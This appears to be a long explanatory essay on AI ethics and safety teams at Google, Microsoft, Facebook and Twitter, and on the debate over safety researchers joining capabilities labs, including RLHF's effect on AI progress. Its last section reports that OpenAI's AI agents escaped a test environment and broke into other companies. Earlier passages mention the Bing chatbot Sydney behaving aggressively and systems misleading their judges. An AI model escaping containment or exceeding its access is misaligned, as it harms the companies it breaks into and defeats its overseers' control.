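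A 2020 case went much the same way. Researchers at Google and Berkeley had found five ways to fool a program that detects deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures or videos of people. The Google researcher asked for a review. Publishing could help forgers but also help people build better detectors. The reviewers approved the paper but withheld the researchers' model.

In December 2020, three weeks after Google ended Timnit Gebru's employment, Reuters reported that the company had added a "sensitive topics" review for papers. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on certain subjects, and a manager had told some of them to strike a positive tone in one paper. Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, warned that blocking papers for reasons unrelated to their quality could become censorship.

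Google openly used the phrase "sensitive topics". Its slides for a Japanese government ministry, for example, listed "Sensitive topics guidance, reviews, escalation" among the ways it put the Principles into practice. In 2022 Google gave AI surveillance and fake news as current examples of such topics and said the list changed with events.

A company can reasonably review papers more closely if they could help criminals. In the voice and deepfake cases, the reviewers withheld software but let the researchers state their findings. Asking for a more positive tone, however, protects the company's reputation without reducing any danger to the public. OpenAI's GPT-2 contract allowed OpenAI to block partners' papers only on safety grounds, but Google published no such limit on its own reviewers.

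In its 2021 report, Google wrote that it had changed its research review "to increase consistency and transparency" after "a prominent researcher left". It did not explain the new rules, so outsiders still could not tell whether criticisms had been removed from a paper before publication.

### The revision of 2025

In 2022 Google moved the Responsible Innovation team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity, a change it called a sign of maturity. Google had already begun to return to military business, making a reportedly "aggressive" bid for a large Pentagon cloud contract in 2021, according to Engadget's *Google now thinks it's OK to use AI for weapons and surveillance*.

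In February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives with three broad commitments to innovate boldly, develop AI responsibly and work with others. It also removed the list of applications it would not pursue. The Washington Post noticed the deletion, which Google's announcement did not mention.

Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, gave the company's reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They argued that AI had become as general a technology as the mobile phone and that governments and international bodies had written standards of their own. They also pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI and wanted democracies to win it. They said Google would still follow "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and check whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks.

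These arguments support working with democratic governments on defence, which the 2018 rules already allowed. They are weaker reasons for not keeping a narrower rule, such as one against weapons that choose their own targets. The remaining language is close to the loosest parts of the old Principles, and an employee who objected to a weapons project could no longer cite a line forbidding it.

In January 2026, an executive said at a DeepMind meeting that Google was "leaning more" into national security work, and Hassabis said he was comfortable with this. In April, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that harmful uses might occur on secret projects "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*.

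Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Common Dreams' *600+ Workers Protest* collected reports that the agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for any lawful purpose, though not for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance without human oversight. Under the reported terms, Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions and must adjust its safety settings if the government asks. A company spokesperson said Google was proud to support national security alongside other AI firms.

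The review system was not built to handle the problem the employees had raised. Google's reviewers were supposed to ask what a system would do and who would use it, but the company may not be able to find out when the system runs on a classified network.

The 2026 letter had far fewer signatures than the Project Maven letter, and refusing the Pentagon's terms now put more business at risk. In 2018 Google could give up one contract without obvious risk to the rest of its government business. In February 2026 the Pentagon had cut off Anthropic, which wanted a contract that ruled out mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and OpenAI had signed a deal soon afterwards.

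Collins (2026) reported in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* that a Google director resigned in June over the military contracts. In July, Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who had tried to stop the deal, published his reasons for leaving in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. He wrote that Hassabis insisted the AI principles "haven't changed". That claim is hard to defend if it refers to the text, but Hassabis may have meant that Google still weighed benefits against harms.

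Google still publishes annual reports on responsible AI and now describes a four-phase process from early research to monitoring after launch. It has moved a 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to Google's global affairs division, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Critics fear that the team will lose independence and access to DeepMind's work. In October 2026 the BBC spoke to several more people who had recently resigned from DeepMind or were preparing to leave over the military use of its AI, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

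## Comparable units at Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter

Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter also set up units to look for harm caused by their AI systems before ChatGPT's release. Like Google's ethics team, these units dealt mostly with unfair treatment and other present harms rather than AGI, because all three companies already used AI in products with millions of users.

### Advice and rules at Microsoft

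Microsoft employed fairness researchers before it had a committee to advise its leaders on AI. Hanna Wallach, who spoke at the Montreal workshop in 2014, and Timnit Gebru both worked in FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics), a research group that was not responsible for deciding what Microsoft sold.

Senior managers at Microsoft pushed for a company-wide body. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, spoke and wrote about the ethics of AI in 2016. Eric Horvitz, a senior research director, then founded the Aether committee with Brad Smith, the company's president. Horvitz's *Aether Committee* dates the founding to 2016 but calls 2017 the committee's first year, while MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?* dates the founding to 2017.

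In that first year a working group wrote three tests for a "sensitive" use of AI. Microsoft had to review a new product specially if there was a significant probability that its use or misuse would:

- cause someone serious physical or psychological injury
- affect someone's legal position or opportunities, such as access to credit, education or a job
- restrict human rights, such as privacy or peaceful assembly

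A program that ranks job applicants would therefore need a review even if it worked as intended. The reviewers compared each case with earlier ones and took the hard ones to the full committee, which could present several options to Microsoft's senior leaders. Horvitz writes that these reviews led the company to turn down some customers and limit what it sold to others, but he does not say how many.

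According to ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, Aether could advise but had no power to make or enforce policy, and this soon limited what it could change. In 2019 Microsoft gave those powers to a new Office of Responsible AI under Natasha Crampton, who had been Aether's chief counsel. Microsoft lists the office's four functions as setting company-wide rules, preparing staff and customers to follow them, reviewing sensitive uses, and helping to shape new laws. Aether continued to advise on new technology, and studied early versions of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot and of GPT-4 months before their general release.

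The office wrote its rules, with help from Aether's experts, in the Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft introduced the Standard internally in late 2019 and published a 27-page revision in June 2022. According to IAPP's *Microsoft unveils framework for responsible AI* (2022), Crampton called it "actionable and concrete" because it set goals that product teams had to meet. Microsoft's rules were stricter than Google's in requiring a review of any product that met one of the three tests, whereas most Google product groups could choose whether to ask for one. But Microsoft still depended on its teams to recognise sensitive products.

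### The limits on emotion recognition

When Microsoft published the new Standard, it also announced it would retire the features of its face analysis service that were supposed to infer a person's emotions, gender or age. New customers lost access within days. Existing customers could use them until 30 June 2023, according to Engadget's *Microsoft will phase out facial recognition AI that could detect emotions*.

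Emotion detection failed the Standard's "fit for purpose" requirement. Crampton wrote that AI systems must be "appropriate solutions to the problems they are designed to solve", as Fortune (2022) reported. Even a program that recognises every smile might not reliably show an employer how a worker feels. Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues at Google gave a similar warning in their 2018 model card for a smile detector.

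Microsoft kept selling facial recognition, which identifies people, but only to customers whose intended use it had approved. Anyone could still use simpler functions, such as checking whether a face in a photograph was blurred.

It is hard to tell how much the office influenced this decision, because activists and academics had already criticised such software for years, as Hill (2022) reported in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* The withdrawal was also incomplete. Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* noted that Microsoft had promised only to end open-ended access for outside developers. It planned to keep the technology in some accessibility tools, such as Seeing AI, an app for people with poor sight. Even so, Microsoft withdrew features that customers were already using, which is harder than declining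 to launch a product, as Google did with general facial recognition.

### The ethics and society team

Microsoft also had an ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's principles. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, it had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. One former employee recalled that product staff would read the Office of Responsible AI's principles and not know how they applied. The team invented a role-playing game, *Judgment Call*, in which designers imagined how their product might hurt people.

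In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the staff that Nadella and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were pressing him hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused. He said the work would continue in the product teams.

Montgomery's argument has some merit, because an engineer inside a product team hears about its plans earlier than an outside adviser does. But that engineer also answers to a manager who has to meet the team's deadlines.

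That year the team had examined Bing Image Creator, a Microsoft tool that used OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E. The team found that typing an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce pictures "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". It suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in several test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes.

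Microsoft dismissed the remaining members in March 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts, which left it without a separate team to help designers apply its responsible AI rules. It kept the Office of Responsible AI, which wrote those rules, and said the number of people working on responsible AI had grown over six years.

### Facebook's turn towards bias

Facebook created its team during the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In March 2018 the public learned that the consultancy, which had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, then asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to start a team that would examine how the company's algorithms affected society. Quiñonero had led much of the work that put machine learning into Facebook's advertising and news feed.

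*How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Facebook had invited Hao to look at its AI work, and she interviewed Quiñonero many times, along with executives and current and former employees, many of them anonymously.

Facebook's team began in April 2018 with five people. They discussed hiding comments that expressed extreme views unless a reader chose to see them, and they hoped to become a central body with the power to stop AI projects that broke its guidelines. But their proposals did not help Facebook grow, and the team received little money.

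In late August Trump and other Republicans accused Facebook and other technology companies of bias against conservatives. Three weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, met Quiñonero for the first time since the team began and asked about bias in the programs that moderated content. Bias became the team's top priority, and the team got more staff and money. In 2020 it merged with a privacy team to form Responsible AI.

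Hao argues that work on bias suited Facebook because it helped the company answer conservative critics and prepare for laws against discrimination by algorithms. Misinformation and polarisation were more awkward subjects because Facebook's ranking programs promoted posts that people were likely to react to, and people react strongly to outrageous ones. In 2016 a company researcher found that Facebook's own recommendations led to 64% of the cases in which users joined extremist groups. A task force later proposed ways to reduce polarisation but acknowledged that some were "antigrowth", and Facebook did not pursue most of the proposals.

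Facebook rejected this explanation. A spokesperson told Hao that the company had created the team "because it was the right thing to do". The company also said that several teams with the relevant expertise shared the work on misinformation, and Quiñonero said his own team could not study everything.

Bias was also a real problem at Facebook, which was running thousands of models and had tested almost none of them for it. The US housing department later accused the company of using race and other protected traits to decide who saw housing advertisements. A team can reasonably specialise in bias if other teams cover the remaining problems. Facebook had more than 150 specialists building AI to detect harmful posts. But detecting a false post does not change the ranking program that promotes it, and Hao reports that she checked Facebook's full list of initiatives and found no team with a mandate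 to change that program. That finding is stronger evidence than her account of Zuckerberg's motives, which rests largely on timing and earlier reporting because Facebook did not let her interview him.

### A tool that nobody had to use

The team's main product was Fairness Flow, which let engineers compare a model's accuracy for different groups of users. A face detector, for example, might work better for one skin tone than another. The tool offered four definitions of fairness, because some definitions conflict.

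Suppose groups A and B each publish 1,000 posts, and 100 of A's and 50 of B's are false. A detector finds 80% of each group's false posts and flags no true ones, so it flags 80 posts from A and 40 from B. Under the team's guidance this is fair, because a group that posts more misinformation should have more posts flagged. If fairness instead required flagging the same number of posts from each group, Facebook would have to let through 40 more of A's false posts or flag 40 more of B's posts, at least 30 of them true.

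According to Hao, policy staff under Joel Kaplan, a Facebook vice president, used this second meaning when they compared conservative and liberal users. A former researcher told her that the staff once blocked a medical misinformation detector because it had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. Many such incidents came before Fairness Flow. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied there was a pattern.

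The Responsible AI team could not make anyone follow its guidance. Teams working on the news feed and advertising did not have to test their models for fairness, and their pay still depended partly on engagement and growth. Facebook had a separate Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people that looked for ethical problems in its products. The company, by then renamed Meta, disbanded that team in September 2022 and said it would reassign most of its members, Fortune (2022) reported.

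### Twitter's test of its own cropping

Rumman Chowdhury, whose start-up, Parity, helped companies audit their AI, told Hao that the Facebook team's work seemed "oddly removed from Facebook as a product". Twitter soon hired her and her staff, and she took charge of its Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, known as META (unrelated to Facebook's new name).

Much of the pressure for this work had come from Twitter's users. In autumn 2020 they complained that the program that cropped photographs for previews favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter's senior leaders publicly promised to deal with it. In April 2021 Twitter announced that META would look for unintended harms in the company's algorithms, and that it might remove an algorithm because of META's findings. In Tech Brew's *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment* (2021), Chowdhury said she would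 have been disappointed by a job that only involved publishing papers.

Chowdhury wanted META, her team at Twitter, to be "trusted consultants" to the rest of the company. Engineers answered questions about each model, META used the answers to rate the model's risk as high, medium or low, and the two groups then tested it together. This gave META influence, and Chowdhury met senior executives regularly, but she did not describe any power to block a model. Other staff handled some harms. For example, a human rights team investigated abuse of journalists and dissidents on the site.

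The cropping program scored every part of a picture for how likely people were to look at it, and centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. Twitter had used it since 2018. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) tested it on photographs of celebrities. They put two people's pictures side by side, recorded which one the program selected, and repeated this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. An unbiased program would select each group half the time.

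| Pairing | How often the program chose the first |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% |
| White people and Black people | 54% |
| White women and Black women | 57% |
| White men and Black men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | 63.5% |

In the first result, the program chose men only 72% as often as women (42 / 58). Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) described this as an 8% difference from parity, which makes the gap sound small.

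The researchers were less sure of the cause. When they scored each picture separately before comparing the two, the preference for white women over Black women shrank, and among men the program now favoured Black men. They suspected that the program gave higher scores to strong contrast, such as light skin against the dark backgrounds common in these photographs, but called this speculative. Always choosing the highest score also made small differences matter more. If two faces in a picture score 0.51 and 0.49, the program crops every preview around the first face and leaves out the second.

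Users had also complained that the program focused on women's bodies, but a small test did not support this. In samples of 100 pictures of each sex, the program missed the head no more than three times, usually because it had picked out something like the number on a sports shirt.

Yee and colleagues recommended dropping this kind of cropping, because even a program that treated all groups equally would decide for people how they appeared. Twitter agreed that people should make that decision, and it began showing photographs of standard proportions in full on phones. But it had started testing this change in March 2021, two months before it published the study, and Chowdhury said the prototype came before her team's published audit. The study therefore explained and supported the change but probably did not prompt it.

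### The bias competition and the closure

In summer 2021 Twitter held a competition that paid outsiders to find more faults in the cropping program. According to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, the winning entry showed that the program was biased towards slim, young and stereotypically feminine faces with light or warm skin. Other entrants found that it was biased against people with white or grey hair and favoured English over Arabic writing. Twitter's own study had covered only race and gender, so the competition revealed faults that its researchers had not looked for. The program was a fairly safe subject because Twitter had already begun to abandon it.

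In October 2021 Twitter published a riskier study, of political posts, which found that its ranking program amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of seven countries, all but Germany. The company could not say why. The program might have favoured right-wing politicians directly, or their posts might have drawn more comments and so ranked higher. Without knowing the cause, Twitter's META team had no obvious fix to recommend.

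Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022. About a week later he began dismissing around half of its roughly 7,500 employees, including the human rights team and, according to one META member, the "entire META team minus one" (Gizmodo, 2022). Musk was cutting costs across the company, so the closure does not prove that he objected to META's findings, but META lost a much larger share of its staff than Twitter as a whole. In *I Watched Elon Musk Kill Twitter’s Culture From the Inside*, Chowdhury (2023) presented his takeover as an example of the harm that unchecked power in technology can do.

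## The dispute over joining capabilities labs, 2015 to 2022

Many people on these teams had joined companies whose technology worried them. The AI risk community argued about this choice from the month OpenAI launched. Some thought a capabilities lab was the best place to make AI safe, while others thought anyone who joined one was bringing a catastrophe closer. *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (Hilton, 2022) reported that by August 2022 OpenAI had roughly 100 researchers making AI more capable, 30 working on alignment and 15 on policy.

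### The case for joining

The labs had the best equipment for safety research. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that safety researchers inside a lab may get stronger models, more computing power, better information and stronger colleagues. OpenAI's alignment team, for example, could retrain the largest version of GPT-3 for its research, while most outsiders could only send text to it through a commercial service.

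A careful lab might also influence its competitors. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy", which ties safety measures to how capable a model is, led OpenAI and DeepMind to write similar policies within about a year. A lab at the front of the field can also test its own systems for danger and warn others credibly. But it has to keep building powerful AI to stay there, and 80,000 Hours considers this a difficult balance to maintain.

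Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI, argued that its leaders took the danger seriously. They had urged employees at company meetings to learn about alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had begun to spend half his time on safety. Hilton thought they would welcome any talented researcher who wanted to lead a new alignment project. He still wanted more alignment research and, if forced to choose, would probably have slowed the work on capabilities. By his figures, one more alignment researcher would have enlarged that group by about 3%, so a single recruit could matter.

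Altman and Mira Murati, by then chief technology officer, had read a draft of Hilton's post. One reader compared the post to a tobacco company's promise of a smoke-free future. Another thought the comparison was unfair because Hilton did not seem to be deceiving anyone, but agreed that the post made OpenAI look safer than it was.

### The case against joining

*Should AI Be Open?*, an essay the blogger Scott Alexander published six days after OpenAI's launch in 2015, describes a race between two developers. Dr. Good tests his AI until he is sure it is safe. Dr. Amoral doesn't test his, so he will win any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the tests.

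Alexander attacked OpenAI's plan to share its research, but he did not tell anyone to refuse a job there. He suspected that the lab was "an act of desperation", a gamble by worried people who needed to get ahead of careless ones. His argument about a race can therefore support joining a careful team that can win, or staying away if another team would only make everyone hurry.

Soon, the part of his argument about publishing applied less well to OpenAI. In an interview that Alexander quoted, Altman had promised that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone." By 2017 Amodei was telling Wiblin that the name referred to sharing the benefits of AI, and that people had been wrong to think OpenAI would give everyone a copy of an AGI. In 2020 OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers.

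Ben Hoffman, the blogger who criticised Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, objected to the lab's existence. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he argued that if OpenAI's research led towards superintelligence, the lab was starting a race with DeepMind, which had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work. If the research did not lead there, OpenAI was drawing money, attention and talent away from organisations working directly on the long-term problem. Hoffman thought the second possibility more likely, but later events fit the first much better. OpenAI went on to build some of the most capable AI systems, and its competitors hurried to match them.

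Hoffman did not doubt the staff's motives. He called his former housemate Paul Christiano one of the most careful thinkers on AI safety he knew, but he couldn't see why safety research and a push for more powerful AI belonged in the same organisation.

Researchers at MIRI were similarly critical. Rob Bensinger wrote *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* in December 2022 from notes by his colleague Nate Soares. Soares thought OpenAI was doing better than some other labs on several counts but was harmful overall. He thought much the same of other organisations trying to build AGI. On this view, a capabilities job could be unacceptable even at the most careful lab.

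One contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* explained why lost time might matter so much. Suppose an alignment problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and that humanity has only five years after the first AGI before someone builds a fatal one. Those five years are enough for half the work, so researchers need 10 years beforehand for the other half. If faster progress cuts the 10 years to nine, they finish only 95% of the work:

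9/20 + 5/10 = 0.95

This is a good reason to start early on problems that take a long time. It is less convincing for problems that nobody can study properly until stronger systems exist. The two sides disagreed about how many problems were of each kind.

Joining could also lend a lab credibility. A critic complained in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that 80,000 Hours' job board listed roles at OpenAI and Anthropic under "AI Safety", although some looked like lobbying or engineering support. A newcomer could reasonably take that label to mean a trusted adviser had checked the job.

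Finally, working at a lab might change how researchers saw the risk. One of the anonymous advisers noticed that employees of capabilities labs tended to think alignment would be fairly easy, and attributed much of this to wishful thinking and social pressure. Another could imagine a worried researcher joining OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, making friends there, and eventually dismissing the risk without hearing an argument that would have persuaded them at the start.

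### Advice that depends on the job

80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should take a job that makes AI more capable, and 11 replied. Readers can't check whether any of the 11 worked for a lab, but their answers show how much the case for or against such work depends on the particular job.

One respondent thought that nobody had a plan for surviving AGI, and would accept only companies that neither pushed AI forward nor published their advances. Another thought that the effective altruism community worried too much about one engineer's effect on progress, and that better safety research at the lab could easily outweigh that effect. Several others were most suspicious of research that makes large general models cheaper to train, and of fundraising or publicity that draws more money into the field. They were less concerned about student projects and about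 applying existing methods to ordinary problems.

The advice also depended on seniority. One adviser approved of taking a capabilities job to argue for safety only if the job was very senior. Another thought the skills junior staff gained could still outweigh the danger they added, but warned that some would keep accepting promotions and never get around to safety work. The suggested precautions were to keep friends who worry about AI, avoid depending on the salary, and do the job well, because managers take criticism more seriously from a strong performer.

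Some outside critics also thought it was acceptable to take a safety job at a lab, provided the work was real safety research and would not end up making AI more powerful. They objected to people building more capable systems to advance their careers or in the hope of influencing colleagues.

80,000 Hours similarly advises against work whose main effect is to speed up the arrival of very powerful AI, but allows exceptions where the reduction in risk is larger. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, Koehler (2024) explained that events since the guide's first version had made the charity more concerned about these jobs.

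### Inside or outside: the ethics researchers

AI ethics researchers faced a similar choice, but they worried less about speeding up AI, because testing a product for bias rarely makes it much more powerful. The greater danger was that a company would use their reputation while ignoring their advice or blocking their papers.

Margaret Mitchell could change products directly because she worked at Google, and Rumman Chowdhury hoped to do the same when she left her audit company for Twitter. Timnit Gebru's independent institute gave her more freedom to publish but less access to the systems she studied.

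Outsiders can do a lot once a product is on sale, as the Gender Shades study showed. Usually only insiders can prevent a harmful launch, because outsiders don't see the product in time. But a company can close an internal team at any time, as Musk did at Twitter, so the field needs people both inside and outside companies.

### How much does one hire speed up a lab?

One of 80,000 Hours' advisers used attendance at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to estimate how much one person contributes to AI progress. About 6,000 authors took part in 2021, so one more would add about 0.017%. Another adviser thought that a few exceptional researchers and engineers produced a large share of all progress, which would make an average like this misleading.

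Christiano has estimated his own effect. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, guessed "wildly" that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top 10. He thought he had increased the rate of progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These figures fit together, since 0.3% of three years is

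0.003 × 1,095 days ≈ 3.3 days

The average NeurIPS author's 0.017% comes to a little over four hours for the same period. If both guesses are roughly right, Christiano had about 18 times the average effect, which supports the claim that talent is concentrated. But it also means one of the field's leading researchers moved the date by less than a week, and most people who take a lab job would move it by much less.

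People also defended lab jobs by saying that someone else would do the same work anyway. 80,000 Hours considers this argument weak. Labs try to hire the best applicant, so the next person would probably do the work less well, and high salaries suggest that labs are short of talent. The same reasoning implies that a good safety researcher is hard to replace.

Labs could settle much of this dispute by using their own records to show how long projects waited for staff and how much they were delayed when an important person left. They would need to show the same for safety projects, because someone who slightly speeds up AI does harm overall only if their work doesn't reduce risk by more than the speedup adds.

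### RLHF as the main test

People in safety jobs may also speed up AI. In a March 2022 post quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, Jan Leike acknowledged that a system built to do alignment research might be similar in design to one that accelerates AI research generally. RLHF is the best case to examine because it began as safety research and was later used to train ChatGPT.

Christiano published his defence of the work in January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training AI on human judgements would cost too much to be practical, so they had little interest in its deeper problems, such as systems learning to mislead their judges. He wanted a working version so that people could study those problems and try more ambitious methods, such as debate.

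He didn't think RLHF had sped up AI much. In his view, training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would have developed RLHF themselves once it became commercially important. He also argued that progress delayed now may come faster later. If labs spend little on AI for years, they can increase their spending suddenly when the systems become dangerous. He would rather a transformative AI system cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a lab that already spends heavily has less room for a sudden jump.

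The longest comment on Christiano's post came from a critic who thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. The critic gave RLHF most of the credit, calling it the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3. He added that ChatGPT was easy to use and that the public had not noticed how good language models already were.

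Some evidence came from two OpenAI models released in 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers, including ones that human reviewers had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. Other readers pointed out that the two models might also have learned from different data. Because text-davinci-002 had already benefited from human ratings, the comparison is better evidence about the reinforcement learning step than about human feedback as a whole.

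In February 2023 the critic pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which had behaved aggressively towards users. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it, but another forum member had guessed that it was trained without RLHF. If so, the critic argued, RLHF might determine whether a company could sell a product. But Sydney also repeated itself more than other models trained without RLHF, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

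Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the numbers than it might seem from their argument. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano was willing to accept that. He estimated that ChatGPT's release brought AGI one to four weeks closer, while the critic estimated about 8 to 16 weeks. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so RLHF's share must be smaller. The critic expected more of the new money to go directly towards AGI, and also worried about Google and Microsoft racing each other.

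Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have invented the method anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing something earlier matters even if others would have done it later, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He thought his team had started early enough to help safety research and before the method had much commercial value.

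Christiano's reply answers the dilemma, but OpenAI's products are evidence against the last part of the reply. The company was selling models trained with RLHF by January 2022, so its early start on safety research also gave it an early start on products. He also conceded that the methods he wanted to try next had needed models about a hundred times larger than he expected, so safety research gained less from the early start than he had hoped.

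He thought there was a better case that safety researchers had done harm by helping to train large language models in the first place. Amodei, for example, had helped build GPT-3. Hilton agreed that the release of GPT-3 had drawn attention to such models and encouraged competition over them, though he saw both advantages and disadvantages in this.

OpenAI could have measured RLHF's commercial value directly by training two copies of the same model, one by imitation and one with RLHF, spending the same amount on each, and offering both to users in the same chat window. This would not have shown how soon another company would have developed RLHF. The critic noted that Anthropic was the only other capabilities lab with its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, and that many of its staff had come from OpenAI. But DeepMind researchers had helped invent RLHF in 2017, so another lab already had people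 who understood it.

On the available evidence, RLHF probably sped up the commercial use of AI, by weeks or a few months at most. Whether this was worth it depends on how useful human feedback turns out to be for aligning systems much more capable than those of 2022.

### Can insiders change decisions?

Insiders have clearly influenced some decisions. OpenAI's policy staff helped plan the staged release of GPT-2, and Google's reviewers kept a general face recognition service off the market. But neither case is a very demanding test of insiders' influence, because the people who built GPT-2 signed the announcement themselves and Google gave up no existing sales.

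Insiders have had less success when their managers firmly disagreed with them. The researchers who reportedly asked OpenAI's board to remove Altman in 2020 failed and left. At Google DeepMind, Alex Turner could not stop the company's military contract.

Hilton withdrew much of his defence of OpenAI in March 2026, when he added a note to his post saying that many of its claims were no longer true and that he had dropped many of its opinions. He also warned readers that OpenAI and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements". This is a serious correction because some of his best evidence in 2022 was what those leaders had told employees at meetings. It suggests that outsiders should give little weight to what a company's leaders say about safety until the leaders have to give something up for it, though it does not prove that OpenAI's leaders were insincere in 2022.

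The best evidence would be a dated record of the times safety staff opposed something management wanted, and what happened next. If staff often won when a lot of money was at stake, the case for joining would be much stronger. Labs have good reasons to keep such disputes private, but an outside auditor could count them without revealing the details.

### Does leaving have any effect?

The departures of 2020 damaged some of OpenAI's safety research. Chris Olah had led its interpretability work, most of which stopped after he left to help found Anthropic, according to Hilton. The alignment team lost fewer people. Four of its seven members were still at OpenAI in August 2022, and none had gone to Anthropic. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two years after the split, so the departures did not stop its progress, though nobody knows whether it would have moved faster if everyone had stayed. The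 departures also led to the founding of another capabilities lab, so they are a poor test of what happens when people leave the industry altogether.

Resignations can have more effect when the people who leave speak publicly. 80,000 Hours reports that until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing employees promise not to criticise it or reveal that these agreements existed. OpenAI stopped after a public outcry. This is a limited success, because a company can change its employment terms much more easily than its main product. Because of these agreements, the silence of people who left earlier is weak evidence that they were satisfied.

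The effect of people who never joined is even harder to see. One 80,000 Hours adviser hoped that conscientious people's refusal to do capabilities work would change the field's culture, and thought that each person who took such a job weakened this effect. Testing this would require labs to reveal how many candidates turned them down over safety and whether the labs changed anything to attract them.

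### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Willison (2026) later reported 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

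The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools were for slowing AI if this ever became necessary, which is a more limited request than the immediate slowdown CNN's headline suggests.

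People who favour joining labs can point out that more than a thousand insiders, some of them very senior, were now asking in an open letter for a way to slow down. A government would find it harder to dismiss them than a group of philosophers. OpenAI itself supported the letter and said, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world might at some point need to pace the development of AI.

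Critics can reply that the signatories had helped create the danger and were appealing to the government because their companies were caught in the kind of race Hoffman had described in 2017. They can also argue from the timing that an accident may have done more to change Altman's mind than years of argument from his own staff. A week before the appeal, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

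Both readings fit the facts, because the letter does not show why the signatories had joined their companies or what those companies would have been like without them. Signing was also fairly easy, since it did not commit any company to slow down. Employees persuading their own lab to accept a limit that its competitors had not accepted, without an accident to force the decision, would be much better evidence for joining. The critics will have the better argument if the labs get the tools and then lobby against using them while most of the signatories still work there.
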